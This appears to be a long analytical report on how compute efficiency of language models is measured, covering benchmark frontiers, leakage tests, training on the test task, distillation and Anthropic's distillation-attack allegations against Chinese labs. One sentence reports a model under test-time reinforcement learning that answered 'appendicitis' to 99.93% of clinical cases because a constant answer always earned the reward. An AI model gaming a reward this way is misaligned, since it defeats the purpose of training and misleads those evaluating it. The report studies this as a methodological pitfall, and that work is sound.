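The models that Zhang and colleagues tested themselves extend to March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed, and include new families such as Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. On most of the benchmarks, the boundaries fitted to leaderboard models remained above the newer models' best scores. This test is more demanding than the quarterly ones because it covers a longer period and different base models. However, many of the newer models are small, including 90 built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 42 built on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, so the evidence is thinner for large models.

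MATH Level 5 was again the main exception, as several models from the new families scored well above the old boundary. The boundary rose mainly at high compute, and models trained with less showed little sign of improvement. Newer methods of teaching models mathematics may work best when the base model is already capable.

For closed models, the researchers used Epoch AI's scores on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark. The S-shaped curve fit these scores about as well as a more flexible curve. But on public leaderboards of frontier models, scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, did not improve with additional compute. A laboratory's compute thus seems to predict its best possible science score much better than its best possible mathematics score.

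### Did leaked questions raise the mathematics scores?

Mathematics scores would also rise if the test questions had leaked into the training data. Zhang and colleagues checked for this kind of leak using AIME 2025, whose questions became public on 6 February 2025. Models released before that date cannot have trained on the questions. If later models did, they should score higher on AIME 2025 than their general mathematical ability would predict.

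The researchers measured that ability with MATH-500, an older set of problems that every model in the comparison could have seen. They fitted the equation

log-odds(AIME 2025) = α + β × log-odds(MATH-500) + γ × (released after the AIME)

to 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, 28 released before the competition and 62 after. The shift γ was positive, at 0.58 log-odds. A later model that should have scored 50% would therefore score about 64%. To test this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the before and after labels among models with similar MATH-500 scores, and found that chance would produce a shift at least this large about 15% of the time (p = 0.15).

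So there is no clear evidence of contamination, but 90 models are too few to rule it out. The shift has a standard error of 0.33, so the true shift could be as large as about 1.1, which would raise a score of 50% to 75%. Even a significant shift wouldn't have proved contamination, because reasoning models became common in early 2025 and may be especially good at AIME problems. The test also can't detect leaks of the older MATH problems, since those could have affected all 90 models. Developers can also prepare a model for a type of question without having the questions themselves, which is a separate problem.

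### What distance from the boundary measures

A model's distance below the boundary shows how much more the best developers have achieved with the same pre-training compute. When two models have the same base, their distances differ only because of what their developers did after pre-training, so the distance measures how fully each developer has exploited the base model.

A model's distance from the boundary is harder to interpret when comparing models built on different bases. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 7.62 billion parameters, according to CodeSOTA's *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens. That comes to 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the roughly 7 × 10²³ for Llama 3 8B, so models built on either are compared with almost the same boundary. If the Qwen base is better, someone who modifies the Llama one may do excellent work and still fall short of the boundary. The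 distance then reflects the quality of Meta's pre-training data as well as that person's work.

DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese open-weight model, is a convenient example because its training compute was 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the level for which boundary scores are published. Epoch AI measured its score on GPQA Diamond at 42%. The boundary on GPQA is 42.4% and the median is 31.5%. After correcting for guessing, DeepSeek-V2 is 1.13 log-odds above the median model and 0.03 below the boundary. With the slope of 0.87 implied by Epoch AI's GPQA fit, these distances are equivalent to compute multipliers of 10^(1.13/0.87), or about 20, relative to the median and 0.9 relative to the boundary. DeepSeek therefore looks extraordinarily efficient compared with typical models, but only about as efficient as the best ones.

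Epoch AI and the leaderboard test models differently, which may make DeepSeek-V2 look better than it should. The highest GPQA score in Hugging Face's table of leaderboard results is 47%, whereas Epoch AI gives Qwen2.5-72B 49% on GPQA Diamond. If DeepSeek-V2 had scored 38% instead of 42% under the leaderboard's procedure, its multiplier would be about 8 relative to the median and 0.4 relative to the boundary. The two standards would still give contrasting results, but the model would have had some room for improvement.

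### A stable boundary and a rising average

Zhang and colleagues find a stable boundary on MMLU-Pro, whereas Mertens and colleagues find 7.5-fold shared progress on the same benchmark, largely with data from the same leaderboard. The results differ mostly because the studies measure change over different periods. All the progress that Mertens and colleagues find came before mid-2024, while Zhang and colleagues put everything up to June 2024 into a single period and test only what came afterwards. Neither study finds progress on MMLU-Pro in the months that both can compare.

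The boundary may well have risen earlier. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a boundary for models of a fixed size. For 13 billion parameters, the attainable score rose from 15% at the start of their data to 52% at the end on MMLU-Pro, and from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5. Some of this comes from longer training. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 18 times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 2, which means 18 times the compute for a model of the same size. At a slope of 0.79 that adds 1.0 log-odds, but the rise on MMLU-Pro is about 2.7 after correcting for guessing. The earliest models probably trained on even fewer tokens than Llama 2, which would explain more of the rise. Better methods very likely explain some of the rest, although the starting figure of 15% is close to chance and depends on a few old models.

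The two studies also track different AI models. When weak developers adopt methods that strong ones already use, the average can rise while the 98th percentile stays the same. On MMLU-Pro at 10²⁴ FLOP, the median model is 0.71 log-odds below the boundary, after correcting for guessing. Mertens and colleagues measured a total of 0.69 in shared progress, so the average could improve by that much again without any model exceeding what the best ones already achieve. They also found much less shared progress among major developers than in the full sample, which fits this account.

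The studies agree more directly on mathematics. Mertens and colleagues find more shared progress on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro, and MATH Level 5 is also where Zhang and colleagues find a rising boundary.

### Better methods that the boundary misses

A new method raises the 98th percentile only if enough models use it. If one laboratory releases three of the 200 models at some level of compute, and those three are far better than the rest, they make up only 1.5% of the group and the boundary hardly moves. The problem is worse on the leaderboard because a few base models dominate it. Llama 3 8B alone is the base of more than 600 entries. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true boundary could be higher than their estimate if their data underrepresent a better family of models. They expect to detect a new kind of recipe when too many later models exceed the boundary, but more than 2%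 of models would have to use it first.

DeepSeek-V3 may be such a case. It was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 75.9% on MMLU-Pro in DeepSeek's own tests, above the leaderboard's highest score of 73%. If the boundary rises from 56.3% at the slope of 0.79, it reaches about 65% at DeepSeek-V3's compute, about 11 points below the model's score. Different test procedures could explain part of that gap. But even if better training explained all of it, a fit designed to disregard the top 2% would treat DeepSeek-V3 as an outlier. Mertens and colleagues were looking for laboratories with exclusive techniques, so their developer effects are more suitable, despite being imprecise.

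The boundary is more useful for planning. A developer with 10²⁴ FLOP available can treat 56% on MMLU-Pro as an ambitious target that others have reached, and has reason to doubt that post-training alone will raise its score much further. On MATH Level 5, a target based on last year's models would probably be too low. Such targets can be updated cheaply, since the researchers recovered nearly the same boundaries at about a fifth of the evaluation cost by testing only selected models.

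## Correcting for training on the test task

A search for leaked questions, like the one with AIME 2025, would miss a broader practice that *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls training on the test task. This is any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks to decide how to train a model. A model that has practised thousands of four-option questions will probably do better on a four-option exam, even if none of the practice questions appear in it.

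The researchers regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, whereas nobody defends putting the test questions into the training data. Developers began to mention such practices in their reports in late 2023. Alibaba added instruction data (examples of requests with good answers) to the pre-training of its Qwen models, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by checking which ones improved benchmark scores, which can prepare a model for a test even if nobody adds practice questions.

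Since 6ND counts tokens regardless of their content, the effect of such preparation ends up in the residuals and looks like efficiency.

### The adjustment experiment

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have gone through pre-training but no later fine-tuning. The models range from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The main benchmarks are MMLU, the four-option predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The researchers divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, and fitted

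accuracy = r + α × max(0, log(C) − cₑ) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is pre-training compute, and cₑ is the log compute at which scores begin to rise above guessing. Beyond that point, accuracy rises with slope α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. They tested all the models again and repeated the regression. If newer models had an advantage only because they had already been trained on similar material, giving every model the same training should remove it.

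The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points. The last five benchmarks are from an appendix, where the researchers reused the models they had already fine-tuned.

| Benchmark | Gap before | Gap after | Still statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |
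| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MUSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |

The newer models' advantage disappears on the two main benchmarks after the extra training. Older models gained far more from it, often rising more than ten points from chance level. The multiple-choice training took three passes through the questions, or about 90 million tokens, which is less than 0.01% of what Meta used to train Llama 2.

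Two further experiments support this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with untouched copies. This created gaps of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger than the real gaps between old and new models. Fine-tuning both groups then closed the artificial gaps.

The other experiment changed the format of the questions. The standard method for ARC Challenge, a science test, checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they led by 12 points when the same questions came with lettered options. On MMLU, removing the lettered options cut the newer models' lead from about 7 points to less than 1. Memorised questions should have helped in both formats, so much of what looked like greater knowledge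 was skill at choosing a letter.

### From accuracy gaps to compute multipliers

The compute multiplier is 10^(θ/α), with α measured per tenfold increase in compute. The paper does not report α, so it has to be assumed. Older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and a slope of 25 points would take them from there to about 70% at the compute of Llama 2 70B, roughly where the plotted scores end. At that slope, the 7.3-point advantage equals a multiplier of 2.0, which falls to 0.95 after the adjustment because the older models are then half a point ahead. For GSM8K, an assumed slope of 35 points gives a multiplier of 3.5 before the adjustment and about 1.0 after it.

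A single multiplier understates the effect on small models. After the older models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, they began to beat guessing on MMLU at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/23 of the compute they had needed before. In a regression that includes many small models, as the MIT one does, a modest amount of this training could look like a very large gain in efficiency.

The adjusted multipliers are also less certain than they look. In a related regression, the researchers estimate the newer models' remaining advantage on GSM8K at 0.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2. That is consistent with a true advantage of 6 points, or a multiplier of about 1.5. On MMLU the standard error is 0.9 points, which is consistent with a multiplier of at most about 1.1.

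The correction works least well on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, the two benchmarks that Mertens and colleagues used. If an older model scores 20% on MMLU-Pro, a newer one with the same compute would score 23.6%. After correcting for guessing, that difference corresponds to a multiplier of 2.8 at the MIT slope of 0.79. The adjustment reduces the multiplier only to 2.0.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their practice material suited these tests poorly. MMLU-Pro has ten options, but most of the practice questions had four, so the models had little practice answering "E" to "J". When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. If only that third of the advantage were genuine, the multiplier of 2.8 would become about 1.4. However, the experiment can't rule out that newer models really are better at harder questions.

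### Qwen, Llama and the Chinese-language models

The same adjustment changes comparisons between developers. Before the adjustment, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Meta's Llama 2 at equal compute, and Pythia, an older family of research models, did no better than guessing on either main benchmark. Afterward, the three families followed similar trends and none appeared superior. The comparison of Qwen with Llama is more informative because their compute ranges overlap. The largest Pythia model used only about a quarter of the compute of the smallest Llama 2, so comparing those two families requires extrapolating a trend beyond the data.

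Across all 56 models, the adjustment moved a model's MMLU rank by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16. Newer models had raised the best score attainable at each level of compute, but the adjustment shrank the area between the old and new frontiers by a factor of five to six.

Another robustness check comes close to comparing countries. The researchers compared models trained mainly on English with models trained on both English and Chinese, most of which come from Chinese developers. At equal compute, the bilingual models led by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. After both groups received the same practice, the gaps were about 1 point and not significant.

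The grouping by language largely overlaps with the grouping by date, so part of the bilingual models' original lead may reflect that they are newer. But the overlap is incomplete, since several Chinese families, including Baichuan and InternLM, had models from before the cutoff, while Gemma and Llama 3 came after it. Whatever its cause, most of the lead disappeared once all the models had the same preparation for the test task.

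### Rankings when every model trains before the test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the adjustment into a general method. They fine-tuned 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters separately for each of 24 benchmarks, using that benchmark's training questions. They call a model's score after this fine-tuning its potential, as opposed to its performance before fine-tuning.

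They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

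Which developers benefited from preparation depended on the benchmark. On Natural Questions Open, which asks for short factual answers, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th of 61 in the ordinary test, below some versions of GPT-2 from 2019. After training on the task, it rose to 14th, while Pythia-12B fell from 23rd to 33rd. Alibaba's models had looked too good on MMLU and far too weak here, so an efficiency ranking based on one benchmark can overrate or underrate the same company.

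The researchers also looked for a common factor behind the 24 scores. The largest factor accounted for 70% of the variation in the ordinary tests and 86% after training, and it rose with pre-training compute. This fits the view that compute matters more once preparation is equal. But a developer whose data improved every skill would also score higher on that factor, so its large share of the variation does not show that developers are equally efficient. Rankings are also a poor way to compare efficiency when models span a huge range of sizes, because two benchmarks can agree on most of the order even if one developer gets twice as much from its compute as another.

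### Practice without a training set

Fine-tuning every model on the same data requires choosing suitable data, and the choice affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter math model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the source.

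Their alternative uses reinforcement learning on the test questions, without the answers. In the first stage, the model practises on a single question with a known answer to learn the format. In the second, it answers each test question 32 times, and the training procedure treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it. This can make a model more consistent and more familiar with the task, but it adds no new facts. The first stage can be essential. Without it, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers to a set of clinical cases, because giving the same answer every time always earns the reward.

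With this method, the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, another math test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Wang and Heckel also compared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that various teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by an average of 27 points in the published results, but the lead almost vanished after the practice. The versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, however, kept their advantage.

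The 27 points come from the original papers and the later scores from Wang and Heckel's tests, so differences in testing may account for some of the change. For example, one fine-tuned Llama model's score on MATH-500 fell from 50% to 46% after the practice that was meant to raise it. But the base model's score rose from 0.6% to 41%, which accounts for over 90% of the narrowing of the gap between the two models.

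To check whether the models had merely adapted to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The two sets of scores were nearly the same.

### Is preparation a real skill?

Treating preparation as noise is easiest to justify for multiple-choice questions. Few people need a model that is good at choosing answer letters, and an advantage that disappears when the format changes is little evidence of knowledge. The justification is weaker for mathematics, because a model trained on 600,000 worked problems may have learned to solve problems, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Someone who wants to use a model without training it further has good reason to prefer one that already has this training.

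In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Apple researchers trained models on web pages selected to resemble the training questions of ten common benchmarks. In fits to more than 500 training runs, this selection gave a compute multiplier of 1.8 to 2.8 over strong existing methods of choosing data. The gain didn't depend on leaked answers, because removing text that overlapped with the test questions barely changed the results.

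But on 39 other benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 44.2%, while a model trained on conventionally selected data averaged 46.3%, so some of the first model's efficiency was specific to the ten tests. When the researchers instead selected data to resemble the 39 benchmarks, the model matched or slightly beat the conventional one on the ten tests, which it had not targeted. Selecting data to resemble tests can therefore reduce general ability when the set of tests is narrow, but seems to improve it when the range is wide enough.

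A separate objection is that fine-tuning can erase real differences between models. If Alibaba spent months finding data that teaches mathematics well, and an evaluator then fine-tunes every model on a large set of mathematics data, the other models catch up and the results no longer show Alibaba's achievement. The adjusted score measures what a model can do after extra training, but a developer may deserve credit for a model that does well without it.

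Some evidence suggests that the adjustment preserves at least part of what distinguishes models. Scores still rise steeply with compute after it, and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt also found that base models that predict ordinary text better before any fine-tuning tend to rank higher afterwards (τ = 0.78), so the order reflects something the models already had. None of this shows that every genuine difference survives. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that practice eventually stops helping and that they gave the models enough of it to reach that point, but they have only indirect support for this.

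The fine-tuning settings could also have favoured older models. For several newer ones, including Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell after fine-tuning until the researchers lowered the learning rate. To address this, they gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and kept the older models' settings unchanged. The MMLU gap moved from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones, so the choice of settings did not produce the main result.

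The range of models is a more serious limit. The original study ends in June 2024, and every model in it was trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. It includes no model from DeepSeek, OpenAI or Anthropic. The researchers repeated the experiment with 36 chat models and got similar results, but those models were small too. In the preprint, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add that a developer's private practice data could be hard to correct for, since an evaluator may have nothing comparable to give the other models.

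### Developer and country residuals after the correction

The correction most directly affects the MIT regression's estimate of shared progress, because the original experiment compares newer models with older ones. Nearly all of that progress came between the earliest and middle periods. The boundary between them, October 2023, is about when developers began to describe putting instruction data into pre-training. A one-time change in how developers prepared models for tests would produce a similar jump followed by a plateau. Such a change probably explains only part of the jump, since most of the newer models' advantage on MMLU-Pro remained after the correction.

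Correcting for training on the test task changes developers' relative positions only if they prepared to different degrees. The differences among the larger companies are small enough for unequal preparation to matter. In the MIT regression, Alibaba's Qwen has a multiplier of 7.0 and Meta has 4.8, a ratio of 1.5. The Apple researchers produced larger ratios just by choosing web pages that resembled the tests. The regression therefore gives little reason to think that Alibaba's methods are better than Meta's in general, or that Google's, with a multiplier of 6.2, are better or worse than either.

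Preparation for the test is a less convincing explanation for the largest residuals. With its compute corrected, DeepSeek-V3 is about 1.8 log-odds above the MIT prediction. A multiplier of 2.8, the most that the Apple researchers gained over a strong baseline, corresponds to 0.35 log-odds at the same slope, or about a fifth of the gap. Post-training can prepare a model much more intensively than choosing web pages can, so the true share may be larger, but nobody has published the adjustment for DeepSeek-V3.

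Evidence up to mid-2024 shows no clear Chinese advantage on MMLU or GSM8K once every model has received the same task-specific training. It is uncertain whether this holds for later and larger models. Qwen2.5 72B leads Llama 3.1 70B by 19 points on MATH Level 5 at almost identical compute, which makes this gap an obvious candidate for the correction, but none of these studies included either model. This correction may be impossible for many leading American models, because some companies do not readily let outsiders fine-tune their closed models.

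## Phi, Minitron and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

Material that prepares a model for a test often comes from a larger model, but a small model can gain much more from a large one than test preparation. A developer may build the small model from the large one's parameters or train it on text the large one generated. 6ND counts none of the large model's contribution. Nvidia and Microsoft, which have the two highest multipliers in the MIT study, both built small models in these ways.

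Strictly, distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities its teacher assigns to every possible next token. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that people now use the word more loosely, for training on text the teacher generates. A company can use the full probabilities from its own models, but a rival that pays for access usually gets only the text.

### Minitron 4B with its parent's compute

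Mertens and colleagues list Nvidia's Minitron 4B with 10^21.4 FLOP of training compute and a score of 18.0% on MMLU-Pro after correction for guessing. For a model with 4 billion parameters, that compute corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens, compared with 18 trillion for Qwen2.5.

Nvidia needed so few because it made Minitron 4B from a larger model, Nemotron-4 15B. It ran sample text through the larger model, measured how much each internal unit contributed, and deleted the units that contributed least, a procedure called pruning. It then retrained the remaining 4 billion parameters on 94 billion tokens to match the larger model's output probabilities. Retraining on that many tokens accounts for the dataset's 10^21.4 FLOP, so the MIT figure apparently covers only the retraining.

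Nvidia had trained the parent on 8 trillion tokens, which took

6 × (15 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

or nearly 290 times as much compute as the retraining.

At 10^21.4 FLOP, the MIT regression predicts a score of 2.9% for a small developer's model from the latest period. Minitron 4B scored 2.0 log-odds higher, of which 1.4 is Nvidia's developer effect and 0.6 is the model's own residual. Together these are equivalent to a compute multiplier of about 350. Including the parent model's compute raises the predicted score to 17.0% and reduces the multiplier to 1.2. The agreement is this close partly by luck, because the slope is so uncertain, but very little of the gap remains to be attributed to Nvidia's skill.

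The correction also reverses the study's comparison with Google's Flan-UL2. Minitron 4B used about a fiftieth of Flan-UL2's compute if only the retraining is counted, but nearly six times Flan-UL2's if the parent model's training is included.

Mertens and colleagues also mention, without giving details, a fall of about 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. That implies a model trained with about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than Liu and colleagues used for each of their 460-million-parameter test models. A model trained from scratch with so little compute would almost certainly score no better than chance. Inherited compute or a wrong token count is a more likely explanation.

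### How much of the parent to charge

Attributing all of Nemotron-4 15B's training compute to Minitron 4B may be unfair, because Nvidia also made an 8-billion-parameter model from the same parent and could use the parent itself. The table shows how the multiplier depends on the share of the parent's compute attributed to Minitron 4B.

| Share of the parent's compute | Total compute (FLOP) | Multiplier relative to small developers |
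|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 350x |
| One tenth | 7.5 × 10²² | 12x |
| One third | 2.4 × 10²³ | 3.6x |
| All | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.2x |

How much of the parent model's training compute to count depends on what the estimate is for. For a newcomer with no large model, the estimate should include all of it, because the newcomer would have to train the parent first. Nvidia already has the parent, so it needs only the retraining compute to make another small model.

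Neither figure is a good measure of skill. Adding up the compute for the whole family seems better, because it avoids dividing the parent's training compute among its descendants. Training models of 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 8 trillion tokens each would take 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training only the largest and pruning it twice takes a little over 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The saving is a factor of 1.8, which is also the figure Nvidia gives. Pruning is useful, but this saving is much smaller than the factor of 350 for one member of the family.

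A regression on individual models can't use the family total directly. An analyst could drop the pruned models, or enter each family once with its combined compute and its best score. Either choice would shrink the sample, which has only 122 models from major developers.

### What Microsoft's Phi models learned from GPT-4

The advantage of Microsoft's Phi models came from their training text, much of which larger models had selected or written, rather than from inherited parameters. The first Phi, released in 2023, was a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers had GPT-4 rate the educational value of a sample of code files, then trained a simple classifier on those ratings to filter the rest. They also had GPT-3.5 write short textbooks and a set of programming exercises.

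Microsoft's report separates some of these effects. In tests with a 350-million-parameter model, filtering raised the HumanEval score from 12% to 18%, and adding the synthetic textbooks raised it to 20%. Fine-tuning the full model on the exercises, which contained fewer than 200 million tokens, made the largest difference, raising its score from 29% to 51%. This looks very much like training on the test task, because the exercises had the same form as HumanEval problems, in which a model completes a short function from its description. The researchers deleted more than 40% of the exercises to remove anything similar to a test problem, and the retrained model still beat a competitor 12 times its size, but the remaining exercises also gave it practice with the format.

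Later reports also give most of the credit to data. The Phi-4 Technical Report, on a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, says that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4. It claims that Phi-4 went beyond distillation, because it beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics questions. On GPQA, for example, Phi-4 scored 56% and GPT-4o 51%. But on SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts, Phi-4 scored 3% and GPT-4o 39%. A small model can evidently learn to reason through exam questions from synthetic text, but it lacks the capacity to store most of the facts that a large one knows.

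It is even less clear for Phi-4 than for Minitron how much of the teacher's compute to count. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text. If we assume the teacher had 200 billion active parameters, writing that text took 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Phi-4's own training took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so adding the compute for writing the text multiplies its total by 1.2. Adding all of GPT-4's training compute instead, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, multiplies it by 26. Microsoft's multiplier in the MIT study would fall from 61 to about 51 in the first case and to 2.3 in the second. Counting all of the teacher's training is surely too much, since the teacher had millions of other users.

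The measured effects of similar techniques offer another check on the 61. Davidson and colleagues estimated a tenfold gain from training on a larger model's explanations, and Apple researchers found a 2.8-fold gain from test-like web pages. Multiplying the two gives 28, which would leave a factor of about 2 of Microsoft's 61 unexplained. Such gains seldom multiply exactly, and both come from other models and tests. Still, data from stronger models and test-like training text could plausibly account for most of Microsoft's developer effect. Some of the rest would be skill, because other companies could also buy text from GPT-4 and few built anything like Phi.

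Small developers also used teacher models. Many of the modified models on Hugging Face's leaderboard were trained on ChatGPT or GPT-4 answers, so the baseline group in the MIT regression has uncounted teacher compute too, and the developer effects measure only differences from that baseline. When teachers improve, all their students can improve, and the regression then records the gain as shared progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly proposes that distillation from ever-better large models is the main reason the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality falls about threefold a year. Its author says he is far from an expert, and he offers no measurement that isolates distillation.

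### Qwen2.5 models with DeepSeek-R1 as teacher

DeepSeek provided a cleaner case in January 2025, when it fine-tuned existing models of very different sizes on the same set of outputs from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The set had about 800,000 examples averaging 5,000 tokens, or 4 billion tokens in total. For the 32-billion-parameter model, one pass through them takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 0.02% of the compute used to pre-train it.

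The table gives the scores that Epoch AI lists. The last two columns are calculated from 18 trillion training tokens for each student and an estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the teacher.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Own compute (FLOP) | Increase if the teacher is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (37B active) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 4 × 10²⁴ | – |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.1x |
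| Qwen 14B student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.5x |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 8.2 × 10²³ | 5.9x |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 1.7 × 10²³ | 25x |

Epoch AI compared such students with ordinary models and found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. On GPQA, for example, the 7B student matches the 49% that Epoch AI measured for Qwen2.5-72B, which took nearly ten times as much compute to train. Like other reasoning models, though, the student uses extra compute each time it runs, which offsets some of the saving.

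The far larger saving on MATH suggests that the students learned how to work through problems more than they learned facts. Long written reasoning helps with a competition problem, but it helps less with a chemistry question if the model doesn't know the chemistry. The 7B and 1.5B students also had a head start because DeepSeek built them on versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics.

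From DeepSeek-R1 to the smallest student, the score falls by 13 percentage points on MATH, 38 on GPQA and 51 on AIME. Most of the contrast between MATH and the other two tests comes from the percentage scale. In log-odds, with GPQA corrected for guessing, the falls are 1.9, 2.5 and 2.3.

The table also shows why we can't just add the teacher's compute to the student's. The 32B student would then have 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost twice as much as DeepSeek-R1, but it scores lower on every test. The 1.5B student would have 4.2 × 10²⁴, so the largest and smallest students would differ by less than a factor of two in compute, while their AIME scores differ by 44 points. Treating all this compute as equivalent would make the regression line far too steep. A small student can absorb only part of what went into its teacher, and how much depends on its size. Marking distilled models with a separate term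 in the regression is probably more sensible than inventing a compute figure for them.

### Savings across a broad set of tests

The savings from distillation shrink when the comparison covers more skills than mathematics and science, and a company that wants to replace a frontier model needs those other skills too. Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, a fully documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, which competed with the best open models of its size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Because Olmo 3 also benefited from data selection and other training improvements, Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on distillation's contribution.

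OpenAI's "mini" models offer weaker evidence. Judging by how fast they run, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons. The mini models do worse on tests of recall, as Phi-4 did, but people comparing two chat answers may not notice this.

From these cases, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold. It considers Chinese and open-model companies that have about a tenth of the leaders' total compute, most of which goes to experiments rather than final training runs. It judges that distillation narrows this gap several-fold but probably doesn't close it.

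A threefold saving, for instance, would reduce a tenfold gap to 3.3-fold. If the follower scored 50%, the leader would score 60% instead of 69% at the MIT slope of 0.79. An analyst who saw only the two compute figures would conclude that the follower was three times as efficient as the leader.

### Anthropic's allegations and the replies

Saving compute this way requires a teacher model, and the strongest ones are closed models that belong to competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of training on the outputs of its Claude models. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

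Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, confirmation by other firms. It says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic describes this evidence in its statement but does not publish it, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, since it competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips.

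Anthropic's later figures are much larger. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. It accuses seven Chinese laboratories in all.

The companies have said little in public. Tiger Brokers' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"* reported in late February that Moonshot and MiniMax had made no formal response. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top public model, to build Kimi K3. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* found no statement from the company. The Reuters report on the September accusations (Jayaprakash, 2026) includes no reply to them.

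Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that one Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, did answer the July accusation on his own account. He joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in the 15 days between the releases of Fable and K3. China's commerce ministry made the same point about timing in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry also called the US claims baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

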